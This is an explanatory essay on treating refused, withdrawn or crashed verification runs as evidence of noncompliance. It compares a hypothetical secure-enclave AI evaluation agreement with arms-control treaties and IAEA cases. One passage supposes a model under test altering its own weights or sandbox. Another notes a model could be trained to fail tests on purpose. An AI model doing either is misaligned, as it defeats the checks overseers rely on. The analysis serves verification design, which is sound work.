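# Treating refusal, withdrawal or a crash during verification as evidence of noncompliance

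## What the rule says, and the terms it uses

Agreements that limit a dangerous technology usually let each party check on the others. Sometimes a check produces no result because a government turns inspectors away, a company withdraws partway through, or the equipment fails. The inspecting side must then decide whether to count the missing result against the inspected party. Arms control negotiators argued over this question throughout the Cold War. It arises again in proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), where inspectors would be checking a computer program and the inspection may take place inside a sealed chip.

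Suppose two rival AI developers, Alder and Birch, work in countries that do not trust each other. They agree that neither will operate a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and they set the danger threshold at a score of 50 on a set of test tasks. Each may test the other's newest model every three months. Birch will not hand over its model, which was expensive to train, and Alder will not show its test tasks, because Birch could then train the model to fail them on purpose. So they load the model and the tasks into a sealed computing environment that neither can look into, on a machine that Birch rents. Forty minutes into the first test, the run stops without producing a score, and Birch blames a faulty processor.

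Since that morning, Alder has learned only that the test of Birch's model stopped. The rule governs what Alder may conclude from that and what it may do next.

### The check and the machine

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Arms control specialists often distinguish monitoring from verification. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft, a retired State Department official who helped run American on-site inspections, writes that monitoring is gathering data, while verification is a political-level judgment about whether a party is complying. He adds that inspection teams are allowed to report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", since the judgment may need information that was not available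 on site. In everyday use, "verification" covers both steps. The distinction matters for Alder because the machine can produce a score or an error message, but people have to decide what it means.

Noncompliance also has two parts. Birch would be in breach if it operated a model above the threshold, which is the agreement's main limit, or if it owed Alder a test and did not permit one.

The sealed environment is called an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software loaded on it. Each party compares this signed statement, called an attestation, with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything in. The protection fails if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer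 collude. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against secret prompts. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires more trust in Google. Google's partners in the pilot were evaluators, and a competitor would probably want a different arrangement.

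A stopped enclave run is hard to judge for two reasons. First, an enclave releases very little information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would guarantee to both sides that each learns only the final result about the other. If a run stopped before producing that result, Alder would have nothing, whereas an inspector escorted off a site halfway through a visit would still have notes and perhaps photographs. Second, the party that launches the enclave in the pilot's procedure can turn it off, which is its only special privilege. Attestation shows Alder which code was loaded, but not who cut the power or why.

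### Refusal, withdrawal and crash

Any verification that ends without a result is an abort, and Birch can bring one about in several ways.

A refusal comes before the run, or blocks something that the run needs. The pilot's enclave executes code only after both parties approve it, so Birch could refuse by withholding approval. An earlier trial by the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic deliberately gave each side the same veto. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each party had to be able to approve or deny every necessary computation. The veto protects secrets, so anyone writing a rule that punishes its use has to define when that use stops being legitimate. Not every gap in access is a refusal. The pilot's team judged it too hard to remove proprietary components from Google's code, so the evaluators could not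 inspect all of it. One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, learned of this and accepted the set-up. If AVERI had objected, the same gap might have looked like denied access.

Birch withdraws if it stops a run that it had allowed to begin, or if it leaves the agreement. States sometimes describe their actions as something short of withdrawal. In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its part in New START, then the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, but insisted that it was not withdrawing. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the United States called the suspension legally invalid and counted Russia's later failures, such as not sending notifications, as additional breaches.

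A crash is a stop that someone attributes to equipment or software, whatever its true cause, so calling Birch's stop a crash repeats Birch's explanation without endorsing it. Some crashes may point to danger even if neither company intends them. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tried to alter its own weights or its sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. They have not tested this, and the fingerprinting they describe happens as software loads, so a halt mid-run would seem to need further checks. But if it worked, a stop that looked like a hardware fault would be a sign of what Alder was testing for.

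Someone other than the party under test can also stop a run. If Alder had rented the machine, Alder could have switched it off and accused Birch. A rule about aborts therefore depends on finding out who stopped each run.

It also depends on what that party knew. An abort is informed if the party has seen the result or can predict it, and blind otherwise. The enclave's design partly determines which it is, because in the pilot's procedure the parties choose beforehand whether one or both of them will receive the result. If Birch received the score first, it could see a 61 and falsely report a broken processor. Releasing the score to both companies at once removes that opportunity, but an abort is then blind only to the extent that Birch can't predict the score. Birch has had its model for months and has surely run its own cyberattack tests, so it may know roughly where the score will fall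 without seeing any of Alder's tasks.

### Three legal forms

A rule that counts an abort against Birch can take three forms, which differ in what Alder has to prove and what Birch can say in reply.

| Form | What Alder must prove | What follows | What Birch can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate breach | That Birch owed a duty to permit the run and did not permit it | Birch has broken its duty to permit verification; the model's score remains an open question | No duty had arisen, Birch gave the access due, or an exemption covers the case |
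| Presumption | The refusal, in the circumstances that the agreement names | The judge must treat the model as over the threshold until Birch shows otherwise | Any of the answers above, or evidence that the model is under the threshold |
| Adverse inference | That the model is over the threshold, with the refusal as one piece of evidence | The judge may count the refusal against Birch, or may give it no weight | An innocent reason for refusing, contrary evidence, or the weakness of the rest of Alder's case |

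New START provides an example of a separate breach. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia promptly exempted all its facilities. Russia cited a clause on temporary exemptions and complained that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of a breach, arguing that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities and that Russia had named none. This part of the dispute was about the text of the clause and who could get a visa, so neither side needed to count warheads to argue its case.

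A presumption shifts the burden to Birch, which must show that its model lacks a capability, and proving a negative is difficult. As Ifft notes, a doubter can always object that inspectors missed the right site or came at the wrong time. Birch can offer to run the test again, an option that a state accused of hiding a missile may not have, but this helps only if Alder accepts that the second run uses the model it asked about. The drafter still has to specify how much evidence is enough. A presumption also has political risks. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s study by the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that if legitimate refusals automatically became prima facie violations (violations on their face, unless someone rebuts them), signing a treaty with inspections on demand would carry substantial risks. A state that wanted to escape the treaty could issue a false challenge,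 wait for the refusal and blame the other side.

An adverse inference requires a judge, but agreements between two rivals often don't provide one. Ifft writes that under the bilateral nuclear treaties, each party in effect judged the other's compliance. If Alder is both accuser and judge, permission to draw an adverse inference adds little, because Alder could already assume the worst. This form of the rule has more force where a third party must hear both companies and give reasons.

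SIPRI wanted every compliance process to assume innocence until guilt is proven, and to keep the word "violation" for cases proven beyond reasonable doubt. Treating refusal as a separate breach can meet that standard, because Alder proves the refusal itself. An adverse inference can also meet it if there is enough other evidence. A presumption of noncompliance fits the standard badly, and anyone who proposes one should admit this and defend it on other grounds, such as the size of the danger or how easily Birch could clear itself.

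### Two claims that sound like one

People use "noncompliance" both for breaking the access rule and for hiding a weapon, which is partly why they confuse the two. When a party refuses access, saying that it broke the rule is a claim about a duty and an event, while saying that it is hiding a weapon is a claim about its motive and about something nobody has seen.

They also do it because there is a plausible argument for the second claim. SIPRI observes that no state will voluntarily submit to an inspection that it expects to expose a violation, and concludes that the real signal of a violation must be the refusal of a warranted inspection. But even if all cheats refuse, it does not follow that most of those who refuse are cheats. The same study notes that a state may also refuse to protect legitimate military or commercial secrets, or because it knows that the other side wants to harass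 it rather than find out whether it is complying.

American officials held two positions at once on whether refusing an inspection was a violation, though one treaty cannot contain both. The study quotes one account of US planning in which a refusal "in itself would be the treaty breach", so inspection worked as a trigger and gathered no information. It quotes another, from the first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, in which the Americans proposed inspections on request and a denial would not have been a violation. SIPRI found the first account more authentic.

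In January 2023, the United States reported separately on Russia's compliance with two New START obligations. It found Russia in breach of the duty to permit inspections. On the treaty's central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, it recorded a concern but made no finding of noncompliance, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* points out. Russia had last declared 1,549. The Association reported that Washington was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, though it thought Russia was probably under it at the end of the year.

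"We cannot tell" is a further claim about the accuser's knowledge. In its report for 2024, the State Department (2025) wrote that it could not certify Russian compliance. In 2003, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported both North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify. After the stopped run, Alder can honestly assert only "we cannot tell", because any stronger claim needs a rule or more evidence.

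### What a drafter has to decide

Whoever writes the rule for Alder and Birch must make six decisions. The order matters, because they must define a refusal before deciding when to excuse one or what consequences it should have.

1. **The wording of the duty.** A draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, borrows the short-notice challenge inspection of the Chemical Weapons Convention and requires access within 24 hours. The same article expressly makes mistreatment of whistleblowers a violation, but has no matching sentence for refused access. A lawyer could argue that the duty implies it; a drafter who wants a separate breach would do better to write it down. The inspection also needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so on the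 face of the text either could block one with a vote and never turn an inspector away.

2. **The route to a finding.** Somebody has to declare that Birch is in breach. Scher and colleagues give that task to the council. Alder could keep it for itself, or the two companies could appoint a neutral panel. North Korea's refusal of inspectors in 1993 tested one such route.

3. **The weight of the evidence.** Here the drafter chooses among the legal forms, and has to judge how much an abort reveals. The most ambitious answer is unravelling, the argument that where silence reads as bad news, everyone except those with the worst results will disclose.

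4. **Faults.** Processors do fail. The agreement should say who examines the machine, how soon the run must be repeated, and how many failures Birch may have before Alder can treat them as something else.

5. **Excuses.** Russia read an exemption as covering every facility it had, and the United States read it as covering particular problems at particular places. Birch will claim trade secrets or safety sooner or later, and the text should say which claims count and who checks them.

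6. **Penalties.** Some consequences need no finding of guilt. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, operators must power off AI chips whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes similar precautionary pauses, at a possibly high economic cost, along with partial penalties meant to deter a party from building one large violation out of many ambiguous ones. Work on detection is of less help at this point: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods for AI agreements, ends its analysis once someone has detected a violation and leaves open what response would deter the next one.

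## How inspection treaties word the duty to give access

The challenge inspection in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty comes from *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that member states have declared. In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to a place in one member's territory that another member has named. Article IX contains the suspected state's duties, and an annex, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the timetable.

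### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Suppose a state suspects its neighbour of filling shells with nerve agent in an undeclared warehouse. It sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request must identify the rules the neighbour may be breaking and include the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location at first, because the Director-General need not send the request and location to the neighbour until 12 hours before the inspectors land. That may be the first the neighbour hears of the inspection.

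The Council has until 6 p.m. to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members (31 states) must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If fewer than 31 members vote to stop the inspection, or the Council never votes, it goes ahead. Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default, under which an inspection cannot begin until their council reaches consensus.

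Once the inspectors have landed, the neighbour has until 8 a.m. on Tuesday to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. By 8 p.m. it must either accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the warehouse or propose another. Its alternative must enclose the whole requested area, so the neighbour can widen the boundary but cannot exclude the warehouse. The inspectors must be at one boundary or the other by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. If the two sides still disagree, they have 72 more hours to negotiate, after which the neighbour's boundary becomes final. In any case, the neighbour must give the team access inside the area the accuser requested by 8 a.m. on Saturday, 108 hours after the landing. Inspectors enter most declared sites much sooner. They reach the boundary within 24 hours and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

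Five days' warning gives the neighbour a long time to empty a warehouse, and the rules for the boundary partly make up for this. As soon as the inspectors arrive, they may film the exits, check departing lorries, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. If the neighbour then keeps the warehouse shut, the team still has traffic logs, photographs and environmental samples. An enclave leaves no such traces, so a rule for enclaves would have to rely more heavily on the refusal itself as evidence.

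Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see inside the site's perimeter. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals the convention lists or their breakdown products. It may ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings to inspect instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

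In return, Part X also requires the neighbour to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way wherever it gives less than full access, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must allow the greatest degree of access compatible with its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use those rules or national security to hide a breach of the convention.

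The inspection can last up to 84 hours, so a team that got in on Saturday morning would have to finish by Tuesday evening unless the neighbour agreed to more time. The final report is due within 30 days. It contains the team's factual findings and its assessment of the access and cooperation it received, including how far these allowed it to do its job. If the accuser asks to send an observer, the neighbour should normally accept, but the only consequence the treaty states for declining is that the refusal is recorded in the report. The Director-General sends the report to every member, and the Council reviews it.

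### What the Council could conclude from a refusal

Suppose the neighbour keeps the gate shut on Saturday morning. It has plainly broken paragraph 10 of Article IX, under which each member "shall permit" the inspection. To find that breach, the Council needs to know only that the team had a valid mandate and did not get in. Paragraph 22 requires the Council to consider whether "any non-compliance" has occurred, which is broad enough to include a breach of the access duty. But neither Article IX nor Part X requires the Council to presume that the warehouse holds shells.

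Paragraph 11(a) comes closest to a presumption. It gives the inspected state a right and an obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". Because the duty is to make an effort, a neighbour that tries hard and still leaves the inspectors in doubt has met it, whereas under a true presumption it would lose. This counts against any argument that the paragraph places the burden of proof on the neighbour and that a state which refuses access has failed to meet that burden. A neighbour that makes no effort breaks paragraph 11(a) as well as paragraph 10, but the Council still has to decide about the shells on the evidence. Nuclear safeguards agreements have a different trigger, the inspectors' own inability to verify.

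The inspectors must assess the access they received, so their report to the Council covers any refusal along with the soil samples and traffic logs. The Council may weigh the refusal as evidence, and the convention has no rule on how heavily. A refusal is therefore a separate breach of the convention that may also support an adverse inference. However, the Council is made up of governments, and some of them will be allies of the accused.

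Partial refusals are harder to judge. Suppose the neighbour opens the warehouse except for one locked room, which it says contains radar parts. Keeping the room shut is not necessarily a breach, because managed access allows a state to protect equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but the neighbour would be in breach if it offered no alternative. If it let an inspector look in from the doorway, the Council would have to decide whether that amounted to every reasonable effort, and would probably rely on the inspectors' view of whether they had been able to do their job. An agreement between Alder and Birch could use the same structure, allowing Birch to withhold part of its software if it gave Alder another way to resolve the resulting doubt.

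The Council's review also covers the false challenges that SIPRI warned about. The Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. If the Council thinks further action is necessary, it can make recommendations to the conference of all members, which can suspend a member's rights or take the case to the United Nations.

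### Why no member has requested one

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force, so none is known to have refused one. The convention's terms may explain why. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused then has up to five days to clean up the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has embarrassed itself, strengthened a rival it still distrusts, and opened its own conduct to review.

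Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also raise concerns without requesting an on-site inspection. Under paragraph 2 of Article IX, a member can put questions to another member, which has ten days to answer. If the answers do not satisfy the questioner, it can involve the Executive Council and ask for a group of experts to examine the available information. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

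Syria's case counts against the more flattering explanation, that the threat of a challenge inspection keeps members from cheating at sites others could name. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the convention, and still no member requested a challenge inspection. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile. A drafter who wants Alder to use its right to test Birch would do better to make the tests routine, as the quarterly schedule in their agreement does, because a routine test can start without an accusation.

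### The President's power to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 made the convention's duties part of American law. Section 306 makes it unlawful for any person to wilfully refuse entry to inspectors. Under section 307, however, the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security.

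The President's power under Section 307 to refuse an entire inspection without offering an alternative is hard to reconcile with the treaty. The national security clause in Part X lets a state take protective measures during an inspection, such as covering equipment or keeping inspectors out of a room, but the state must still offer them another way to settle the suspicion. The treaty's reference to constitutional rules on searches would help an American official who needed time to get a warrant, but it does not cover a President's judgment about security. The United States could not have secured an exemption when it joined, because the convention forbids reservations to its articles.

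The act breaches nothing until a President uses it, because "may deny" leaves room to comply. But a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty, so the first denial of a valid challenge inspection would put the United States in violation of paragraph 10, whatever section 307 provides. The act also gives other members a precedent for writing similar exemptions.

Birch could face the same conflict if its government forbade a test that Birch had promised Alder. Birch would then have to break either the agreement or the law. The agreement should specify whether a government order would excuse Birch for refusing the test.

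### Access under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has similar wording but gives the inspected state more control. It has never entered into force, so its rules on access are also untested. A member that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve it within 96 hours of the request. A suspected state can therefore avoid an inspection if enough members vote no or abstain, whereas under the chemical convention it needs 31 votes to stop one.

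The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections* reproduces an American commentary on the treaty's inspection rules. An inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more. According to the commentary, the inspected state has the final say on any access, but it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Where it restricts access, it must take other steps to demonstrate compliance. Refusing inspectors access to a particular valley is therefore less clearly a breach than refusing them entry in the chemical case. The Council would have to consider what else the state had done to address the suspicion.

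The drafters paid closer attention to indirect refusals, in which a government obstructs an inspection without denying access, by rejecting the inspectors or delaying their visas. Under the rules that the Federation of American Scientists describes, a state can strike individual inspectors from the list in advance, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection. It must accept enough inspectors for inspections to be possible, and it must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or as soon as the team arrives. A similar visa deadline would have narrowed the dispute over New START, which was partly about visas.

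The rules also cover a site that a state controls on another country's territory, such as a military base in a country outside the treaty. If the host country keeps the inspectors out, the inspected state must demonstrate that it took all necessary measures to get them in. It therefore bears a burden of proof about its efforts to arrange access, but not about whether it tested a bomb. Birch rents the machine on which Alder's test runs, so it would be in much the same position if the machine's owner cut the power. Birch could reasonably have to prove that it did what it could to keep the machine running, but failure to prove that would establish nothing about its model.

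### Sweden's verification by challenge

Diplomats argued over the duty to admit inspectors from the first test ban talks onward. By the mid-1960s, the United States and Britain insisted on on-site inspections to check a ban on underground tests, while the Soviet Union maintained that no international inspection was necessary. In 1966, Sweden suggested that inspections could be voluntary if refusing one had consequences. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes Sweden's proposed procedure from the conference records.

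A state that recorded a suspicious tremor in another country would first present its evidence and ask for an explanation. The suspected state would be expected to reply with its own evidence, since it had every interest in clearing its name. If it ignored the request or failed to remove the suspicion, the accuser could challenge it by demanding an inspection. If it ignored that demand too, particularly on several occasions, the accuser could leave the treaty. Sweden told the conference that a state leaving on these grounds must be ready to document its suspicions for the Security Council. Sweden saw the threat of withdrawal as the "decisive challenge", which might induce the accused state to invite inspectors after all.

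Under the 1966 wording, a refusal would entitle other states to withdraw without anyone having to find the refusing state guilty. This avoids the problem of proof but has drawbacks. Withdrawal releases the accuser from its own promise, so it can resume testing, but this is a poor remedy if it wants the other side to stop. It also ends the accuser's obligations to every other member, including those that had answered every question. A state looking for a way out could use a refusal as a pretext, as SIPRI later feared, although having to publish its evidence would make that harder.

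Sweden proposed a softer version in a draft treaty in April 1969. The draft required states to cooperate in good faith in clarifying suspicious events, but let each state decide whether to invite inspectors. According to the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1969), the Czechoslovak delegate, Tomas Lahoda, welcomed the draft but asked Sweden to explain how three of its control provisions fitted together. In the revised draft of 1971, the provisions with the same numbers cover offering an inspection, proposing other ways to clear up an event, and reporting a state that fails to cooperate. Lahoda had identified a weakness in the draft, which let states decline to invite inspectors but did not make clear when declining became a failure to cooperate.

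The 1971 revision, which Sweden's ambassador recirculated at the United Nations in *Lettre datée du 27 octobre 1975, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Rydbeck, 1975), did not resolve this. A state may propose an inspection on its own territory and set the terms for carrying it out. Any party may report to the Security Council and the other members that, in its opinion, another party has not cooperated as fully as possible. A party may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must describe those events. The draft does not link such a report to the right to withdraw, and each state judges for itself whether there are grounds for either. Declining to invite inspectors would not be a breach on its own, though it could be part of a failure to cooperate in good faith.

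Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, defended this approach during talks on chemical and biological weapons. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1970) contains her argument that verification need not be perfect to deter. Sweden had assumed in its own calculations that a one-in-ten chance of exposure would deter a violator, because exposure would be politically damaging. The United States thought that figure too low. On Sweden's assumption, a treaty could still deter cheating despite an occasional refusal, since the violator might be exposed by other means. If the United States was right, a treaty with voluntary inspections would be too weak a deterrent.

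Myrdal also wanted to separate investigation from political judgment. Under the procedure she preferred, a complaint would go to the Secretary-General, experts would investigate, and only then could the complaining state take the matter to the Security Council. She hoped these stages would spare states from making public accusations too early. The chemical convention divides the work similarly. Inspectors report on access, and its Executive Council decides what their findings mean.

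### New START after the refusal

New START is the only text compared here under which a refusal was followed by a formal finding. The treaty allowed Russia and the United States up to 18 inspections each per year. It provided no neutral arbiter, and disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where neither government could outvote the other. The two governments had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so when Russia exempted its facilities in August 2022, it was declining to resume inspections that had stopped for a reason unrelated to compliance.

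The State Department found in January 2023 that Russia had breached procedure by refusing inspections and by failing to convene the commission on time. The second breach meant that Russia was also avoiding the body where the two sides might have settled the dispute. The department recorded only a concern about Russia's compliance with the warhead limit.

Russia suspended its participation in New START the month after the finding. In June 2023 the State Department announced countermeasures, which included withholding notifications about American missiles and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It could not be renewed because its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Neither country now owes the other an inspection under New START, so a refusal today would not breach the treaty,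 and intelligence analysts would have to judge what it suggested about warhead numbers.

The texts differ as follows:

| Text | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Legal form of a refusal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One member's request, unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Access within 108 hours of landing, sooner at most declared sites | Separate breach; the Council may also draw an adverse inference | Executive Council, which can refer the case to all members |
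| Test ban treaty (not in force) | One member's request, if at least 30 of 51 Council members approve | Council decides within 96 hours | Breach if the state makes no reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance by other means | Executive Council |
| Sweden's 1966 proposal | A suspicious event that the accused has not explained | None in UNIDIR's account | Grounds for others to leave the treaty, with no finding of breach | Each party for itself |
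| Sweden's 1971 draft | A suspicious event | None for cooperating; three months' notice to leave | Possible failure to cooperate in good faith | Each party for itself, with a right to report to the Security Council |
| New START (expired February 2026) | The other party's notice, up to 18 times a year | Short notice under the treaty's protocol | Separate breach | Each party for itself, after talks in a joint commission |

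## How the International Atomic Energy Agency moves from refusal to a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each of these countries declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors measure it. Moving material out of peaceful use, whether into a bomb or for an unknown purpose, is called diversion. If a government keeps inspectors out, they can't learn whether it has diverted anything, but the IAEA's rules allow its Board of Governors, a committee of 35 countries, to act before anyone knows.

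### The steps in the standard agreement

Most of these countries have signed a version of a model agreement that the agency published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Its central paragraphs keep the same numbers in each country's agreement, so paragraph 19 of the model is Article 19 in both North Korea's agreement and Iran's.

A country first sends the agency a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors then take measurements and compare them with the list. If the figures disagree, they ask the country to explain, and if the explanation does not help, paragraph 73 allows a special inspection. The agency may make one when it considers that the country's information and the results of routine inspections are not enough for it to do its job. Special inspectors can ask to see records and places that routine inspectors have no right to see. Unlike a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention,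 a special inspection does not require an accusation from another government.

Paragraph 77 weakens this power. The agency must consult the country at once and obtains the extra access "in agreement with" the country. A government that refuses the first request can therefore say that it has broken no promise and merely hasn't agreed. The dispute would normally go to the Board or to three arbitrators, and appointing the arbitrators could take two months.

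Paragraph 18 prevents a country from using that procedure to stall. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no diversion has taken place, it can call on the country to take that action without delay, even while a dispute is pending. A country that then keeps a site closed is defying a Board decision.

If the doubt remains, the Board may find under paragraph 19 that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, and may then report the country to the United Nations Security Council. The Board can make this finding without saying where the material went.

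The order in which governments wrote the rules supports that reading. The agency's Statute, adopted in 1956, already told the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. When a committee of member states negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, it also let the Board make that report if the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, without requiring a finding that material was missing. A country that locks inspectors out controls the evidence of diversion, so a rule that required such evidence would have rewarded countries for locking them out.

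Paragraph 19 also protects the country. Before acting, the Board must take account of the assurance that earlier inspections have provided and give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to supply any reassurance the Board needs. The model agreement does not specify how long that opportunity should last. The opportunity matters because the country cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration, as it can most other disputes.

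Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it finds, while under paragraph 19 it "may" report that the agency cannot verify. Article XII.C sets no deadline, which became important in Iran's case.

Under these rules, refusing access that the agreement requires is a separate breach. Paragraph 19 also lets the Agency officially declare that it cannot tell whether material was diverted, and this declaration has consequences. As with a presumption, the country has to provide the reassurance, but the Agency does not conclude that a country that fails to do so has diverted anything. Alder could use a similar clause after the stopped run without having to claim anything about Birch's model.

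### North Korea, 9 February to 1 April 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the country declared its nuclear material the next month. The declaration included some plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. If North Korea's account was right, the samples should have matched each other and the history of the fuel. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they matched neither each other nor the fuel's history. In January 1993, the agency told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, in grams or kilograms.

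Two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre might have held waste that would settle the question. Agency officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground floor, which they had not seen. North Korea refused another visit, objecting that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party.

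On 9 February the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. He asked for records that would explain the mismatches and access to both sites to take samples. North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, came to Vienna with experts for talks on 20 and 21 February, which made no real progress.

The Board met the next day. On 25 February it decided, without a vote, that access to the information and the two sites was essential and urgent. It told Blix to keep talking and to report back within a month. He proposed sending a team from Vienna on 13 March.

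On 10 March Choi replied that his government was postponing any decision about the team. The United States and South Korea had resumed a large military exercise, Team Spirit, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". Blix answered the same day that this could not delay the safeguards agreement. Two days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and Blix pointed out that its obligations would continue during the three-month notice period.

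On 16 March Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive the agency's inspection teams. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March. The next day Blix warned that without access he would have to report non-compliance at the end of the month. He wrote that military status did not exempt a site, but he offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea replied on 30 March that it was ready to consult about the agreement but would not discuss special inspections.

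On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board adopted resolution GOV/2645. The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) contains two findings in separate paragraphs. The first is that North Korea was in non-compliance with its obligations under the safeguards agreement. The second, which cites Article 19, is that the agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not find that diversion had occurred. It called on North Korea to remedy its non-compliance, "including by granting" the access that Blix had requested.

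Blix's report to the Board specified the breaches behind the first finding. North Korea was denying the information and sites he had sought through a special inspection, as well as access for ad hoc inspections, the ordinary visits it had accepted since May 1992. As a result of both denials, the agency could not carry out verification.

North Korea maintained throughout that refusing was not a breach. In its statement of 12 March, it argued that inspecting a military installation had nothing to do with the safeguards agreement and was outside the agency's competence. It also argued that opening one site would legitimise American spying and that the Americans would then demand another. In his last telex, Choi complained that agency officials were creating the impression that his country rejected the whole agreement, when it had even let them into important military sites. He wrote that if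 anyone had failed to comply, it was the officials.

Until 25 February this argument had some merit, because paragraph 77 provides for access by agreement and North Korea had not agreed. It became much weaker once the Board made its decision under Article 18. When North Korea turned away every team on 16 March, it could also no longer rely on its best argument, because it had no comparable objection to ad hoc inspections. The first finding would therefore have stood even if North Korea had been right about the two sites.

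The Board could fairly claim to have given North Korea a chance to reassure it. Blix asked in writing five times for access, received a delegation in Vienna and offered to limit what inspectors would see. North Korea also knew what refusing would lead to, since its statement of 12 March predicted that the United States would charge it with failing to implement the special inspection and take the matter to the Security Council. The Board took both steps less than three weeks later, so in this case a predictable penalty did not deter the refusal.

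### Syria, from one visit to a finding

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following spring, the United States said the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building there.

Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria replied that the destroyed building had been military, with no nuclear purpose, and that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. The agency considered this unlikely and asked to return, and to see three other places that might have been connected to the building. Syria refused both requests for almost three years.

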